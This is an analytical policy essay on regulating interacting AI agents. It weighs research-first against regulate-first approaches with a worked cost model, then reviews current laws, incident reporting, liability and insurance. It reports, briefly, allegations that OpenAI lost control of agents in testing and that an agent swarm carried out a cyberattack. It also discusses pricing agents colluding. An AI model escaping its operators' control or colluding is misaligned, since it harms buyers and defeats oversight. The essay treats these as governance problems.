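In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" AI policies, because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond what existing technology allows. They published the paper during the fight over SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill in California that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed five days later.

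The argument for funding research first applies well to interacting agents because nobody can yet say exactly what a rule should require. An aviation regulator can set a minimum distance between drones and check whether operators keep to it, but a ban on collusion between agents is much harder to check without a reliable competitive price for comparison. A rule against cascades has a similar problem, because a company might make every agent as resistant as the law required and still run a dangerous system if each agent contacted too many others.

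Broad rules can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. This was an emergency order about access, not a law on interacting agents, but a law that required agent IDs before anyone could reliably issue and check them might similarly shut out honest traders.

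Small companies may suffer most from such burdens. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said in December 2026 that conflicting state rules could drive some small services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of the money is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is poor evidence of what a rule on interacting agents would cost.

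Supporters of research also worry that early rules will fix poor designs in place. If a law required every marketplace to use today's format for agent IDs, it would make an already entrenched protocol even harder to replace. Legislators sometimes keep rules that lack good evidence, such as the order-to-trade limits in MiFID II, but they can also change their minds quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. So a law that goes too far too early may not last, and its replacement may be weaker than a more modest law would have been.

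OpenAI's leaders have argued for learning through wide use. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki compared AI safety to road safety, where better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safe enough for general use without stopping people from driving. The comparison also supports their critics, because the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, about 60 years after the Model T went on sale. By then, crashes were killing around 50,000 Americans a year.

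### The case for regulating first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating may make that evidence harder to get.

One of their reasons is that harm can occur before researchers have proved that a risk exists. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and the successes made it easier to ignore engineers' warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A market full of AI agents might also run well for months and then fail suddenly because an update had made its agents slightly easier to fool.

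Casper and colleagues also point out that companies choose what to disclose. For example, California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). On these figures, a researcher who relied on public information would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

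These are allegations, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. OpenAI also published a technical report on the July attack and let METR investigate it, which the law did not clearly require. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. If that is true, the other laboratories presumably have undisclosed incidents too, which strengthens the case for a general duty to report.

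The last part of the argument concerns motives. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook that industries used against rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded efforts to cast doubt on the science, then called for more research. Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing in their statement that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument was wrong.

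Delay is particularly harmful in a field that changes this fast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to stop states from passing certain AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. A grant programme that funds two-year projects and then takes a year to publish the results would also take three years.

### How far apart the two sides are

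Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce evidence and usually cost less.

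Bommasani and colleagues reserved their high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, which would not include most process rules. They also wanted more transparency and an early warning system. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani warned against being paralysed by a lack of good evidence and acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to block regulation.

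The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether disclosure should be compulsory. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues thought researchers still needed to study which developers should have to disclose information, and how much. Casper and colleagues would require disclosure now and accept that a few companies will do unnecessary paperwork. For interacting agents, requiring disclosure now seems better where the paperwork is simple, because a voluntary system will miss the company whose records matter most.

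The British data protection regulator is applying existing law while it gathers evidence for new rules. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it said an agent's autonomy was no excuse for breaking existing law and opened a six-week call for evidence to shape a statutory code on agents. The regulator can therefore act on clear breaches while it learns about harder cases.

### A worked example

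Suppose a government is worried that pricing agents on online marketplaces will collude. It could limit how many sellers on each marketplace may use the same AI model. The rule would cost £20 million because some shops would have to use worse software. Without the rule, collusion would cost buyers £100 million. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the agents will collude.

If the rule stops all the collusion, adopting it now costs 20. Having no rule costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. The government could also fund research and adopt the rule only if the research finds collusion. Suppose that the research is free and always gives the right answer. There is a 0.7 probability that the agents don't collude and the government avoids the cost of the rule. Otherwise the rule still costs 20, and buyers also suffer whatever harm arrives during the wait. If d is the share of the harm that arrives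 during the wait, the expected cost is

0.3 × (20 + 100d) = 6 + 30d.

Research first costs less than a rule now if 6 + 30d is below 20, or d is below about 0.47. For example, if the problem would last ten years, with the harm spread evenly, two years of research would make d equal to 0.2. Research first would then cost 12, compared with 20 for a rule now.

A rule written now might also be badly designed. If it stopped only half the harm, its expected cost would be 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35, compared with 30 for having no rule. Research first would then be the best option if d is below 0.8, because its expected cost would be less than 30. This assumes that the research leads to a rule that stops all the remaining harm.

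Other assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Rule now | No rule | Research first | Research first is cheapest while d is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 30 | 6 + 30d | 0.47 |
| A rule written now stops only half the harm | 35 | 30 | 6 + 30d | 0.80 |
| The research costs 5 | 20 | 30 | 11 + 30d | 0.30 |
| If the harm is real, there is only an even chance that research leads to a rule | 20 | 30 | 18 + 15d | 0.13 |
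| The rule costs 60 if it comes after the research | 20 | 30 | 18 + 30d | 0.07 |
| The rule costs only 2, now or later | 2 | 30 | 0.6 + 30d | 0.05 |

The cost of the research matters much less than whether the government will act on the findings, as the history of acid rain suggests. Government action is hard to predict in the United States at the moment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for making the most advanced developers adopt risk frameworks, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

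The row where the later rule costs 60 illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. Suppose that the use of pricing agents, and the harm they do, doubles every year for five years. Only 3/31 of the harm, or about 10%, would occur during a two-year wait, but many more shops would depend on the agents by the end of it. If that tripled the cost of the rule, researching first would cost about 21, slightly more than acting now.

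The last row shows why Casper and colleagues can ask for less evidence before adopting a rule that imposes little burden. If such a rule works, waiting to find out whether it was necessary gains little. However, most process rules reveal harm but don't prevent it, so the row applies best to light protections, such as requiring agents to obey a stop order.

### What current law requires

Companies already have legal duties that affect interacting agents, but most of these duties stop at a single model or a single company.

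The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that providers should consider. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) welcomes it as the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. The code is an advance, but each provider assesses only its own model. A provider can test many copies of that model together, but it has no right to include a rival's unreleased model, and no provider has to assess the market where both models will operate.

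The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that laws of this kind divide duties between the developer of a system and the company that deploys it. An agent that buys laptop chargers for a school would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, each company would have to keep its own logs, but nobody would have to combine them to find out where the order went wrong. Most of the human supervision duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 (Glassman, *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, 2026).

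California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand pricing agents that each overcharge their customers slightly would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

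A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's law uses the same threshold. This threshold doesn't account for how many agents run on a model or how often they interact with unfamiliar parties, which matter more for cascades and collusion.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, each of which operates within a single company. An auditor at one AI laboratory would see only that laboratory's side of an exchange with another company's agent.

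Another Californian law comes closer to regulating interactions. Since January 2026, it has barred sellers from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. But the agents in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues kept prices high without an agreement, so it isn't clear that the law would cover them.

General laws can fill some of the gaps. California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, without relying on a special law for agents. But a lawsuit needs a defendant, and Franklin and Rachman (2026) note in *Q&A* that laws deal with individuals or organisations, which leaves open how to treat a swarm of agents. The July swarm belonged to OpenAI, so the state knew whom to sue. If agents from 700 companies had carried out the attack, each company could have blamed the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that some gaps of this kind cannot be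 closed by individual organisations or voluntary coalitions.

### Reporting duties that supply research data

A duty to report incidents could give researchers data without restricting what agents may do. In the worked example, suppose d is 0.5. Research first then costs 6 + 15 = 21, slightly more than a rule now. If a reporting duty that costs 2 halves the wait, d falls to 0.25 and the total is 2 + 6 + 7.5 = 15.5, which is less than the cost of either a rule now or research first without the duty.

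A useful report on interacting agents would need more than existing laws require. It would identify the model behind each agent, the messages it sent and received, the time of each message, and a transaction number that also appears in the other companies' reports. The regulator could then match the reports and give approved researchers access. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, including incident reports and records of shutdown procedures, but most concern a developer's own systems, so a legislator who adopted the list would have to add a way to match records between companies.

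Companies may object to the cost, but Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is less true of a small shop that uses someone else's agent, so the duty should probably fall on marketplaces and large developers. Many companies don't know how many agents they have. At a meeting of corporate lawyers described in Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026), most participants said it was difficult to list them all.

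A harder problem is that companies may stop recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against keeping such records, because a court might see them later. A duty to report known incidents could therefore encourage companies to avoid learning about incidents. Casper and colleagues would require companies to keep the records and let courts compare them with those of competitors.

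Another answer is to reduce liability for companies that log and report what their agents do, as proposals described in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) would. This would encourage reporting, but a company whose agents had colluded to fix prices might escape punishment just by keeping good records. Legislators could limit the protection to accidents and require companies to repay any profit from the harm.

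### Rules that take effect when a test exists

A legislature could pass a rule now but delay its effect until someone can measure compliance. For example, the rule might require marketplaces to test pricing agents for collusion, starting six months after a standards body approves a reliable test. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint, which would match conditions that might arise in society with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely collusion is could still agree on what to do if a test finds it.

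The legislature would need to define "reliable" carefully. Suppose a test catches 90% of colluding agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of 10,000 agents collude, the test will flag 90 of them along with 99 honest agents. More than half of the flagged agents would be honest, so a flag could justify an inspection but not a fine.

Companies that expect to fail the test would also have a reason to dispute every draft of it, so the rule might never take effect. A deadline would help. For instance, if no test exists after three years, a simpler rule could apply instead, such as a limit on how many sellers may use the same model. Companies that dislike the simpler rule more than the test would then have a reason to help finish the test.

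In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start once technical standards were ready, or by a fixed date at the latest. The final law used only fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but can arrive before the standards are ready.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm its agents cause, so the government doesn't have to know in advance how to prevent it. The company can choose the cheapest precautions, and its insurer may demand better ones. Legal 500 reports that some insurers already adjust their prices and coverage limits based on a company's AI controls.

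However, liability depends on finding the agent that caused the harm, and the best attribution methods still often choose the wrong one. The law is also unsettled. In August 2026, an American appeals court cancelled a temporary order in Amazon's case against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent, and lawyers still disagree about whether the user or the agent "accesses" a website. Collusion adds another difficulty because it spreads losses widely. If a million drivers each overpay by £20 for petrol, they lose £20 million in total, but hardly any will sue.

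An insurer can't safely price the risk of AI agent failures without knowing how often copies of a model fail together. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer receives no claims in most years and 10,000 about once a century, which could bankrupt it.

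Legal 500 reports that insurers want more evidence about agents, and that many existing policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurance is therefore unlikely to replace public research for now. A government could start by funding measurements of shared failures and giving the results to insurers.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's five actions

Some combination of these approaches also appears in a memo on governing multi-agent AI that came out of a workshop held by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts in Paris. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, lists five areas for action, each with a serious difficulty:

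| Action | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Standard agent IDs, registers of models, and systems for tracing who is responsible | IDs can expose private dealings, and owners can copy an agent along with its ID |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | An agent that passes in a testbed may behave differently among strangers |
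| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, with automatic containment as fast as the agents | False alarms stop honest trade, and an open environment has no single operator to do the monitoring |
| Report | Reports of incidents before they grow into wider failures | Each company sees only part of an incident and may fear being sued |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance, and standards for what organisations buy | Attribution is unreliable, and insurers lack data |

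Without agent IDs, a regulator may be unable to tell whether ten reports of failures concern ten agents or one. Test designers need these reports too, because otherwise they have to guess which failures to include. A government that waited for good IDs before asking for reports would lose years of data, so it could begin with reports from marketplaces that already know their sellers.

The list is also less clear about who should do the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation held a follow-up seminar on 10 September, announced in *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), to discuss which organisations are best placed to carry out each action. This matters because several actions could easily end up with no one responsible for them. An AI laboratory can test its own agents, for example, but it would gain little from paying for a register that mainly helps its competitors' customers.

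Procurement standards are probably the easiest place to start, because a government can set them for its own purchases without a new law on AI. A health ministry could refuse to buy scheduling agents unless the supplier keeps synchronised logs, accepts stop orders and lets approved researchers test the agents alongside those of other suppliers. If a requirement proved useless, the ministry could drop it from the next contract. But its contracts would not affect businesses that sell nothing to the ministry, such as two petrol stations whose agents keep prices high.
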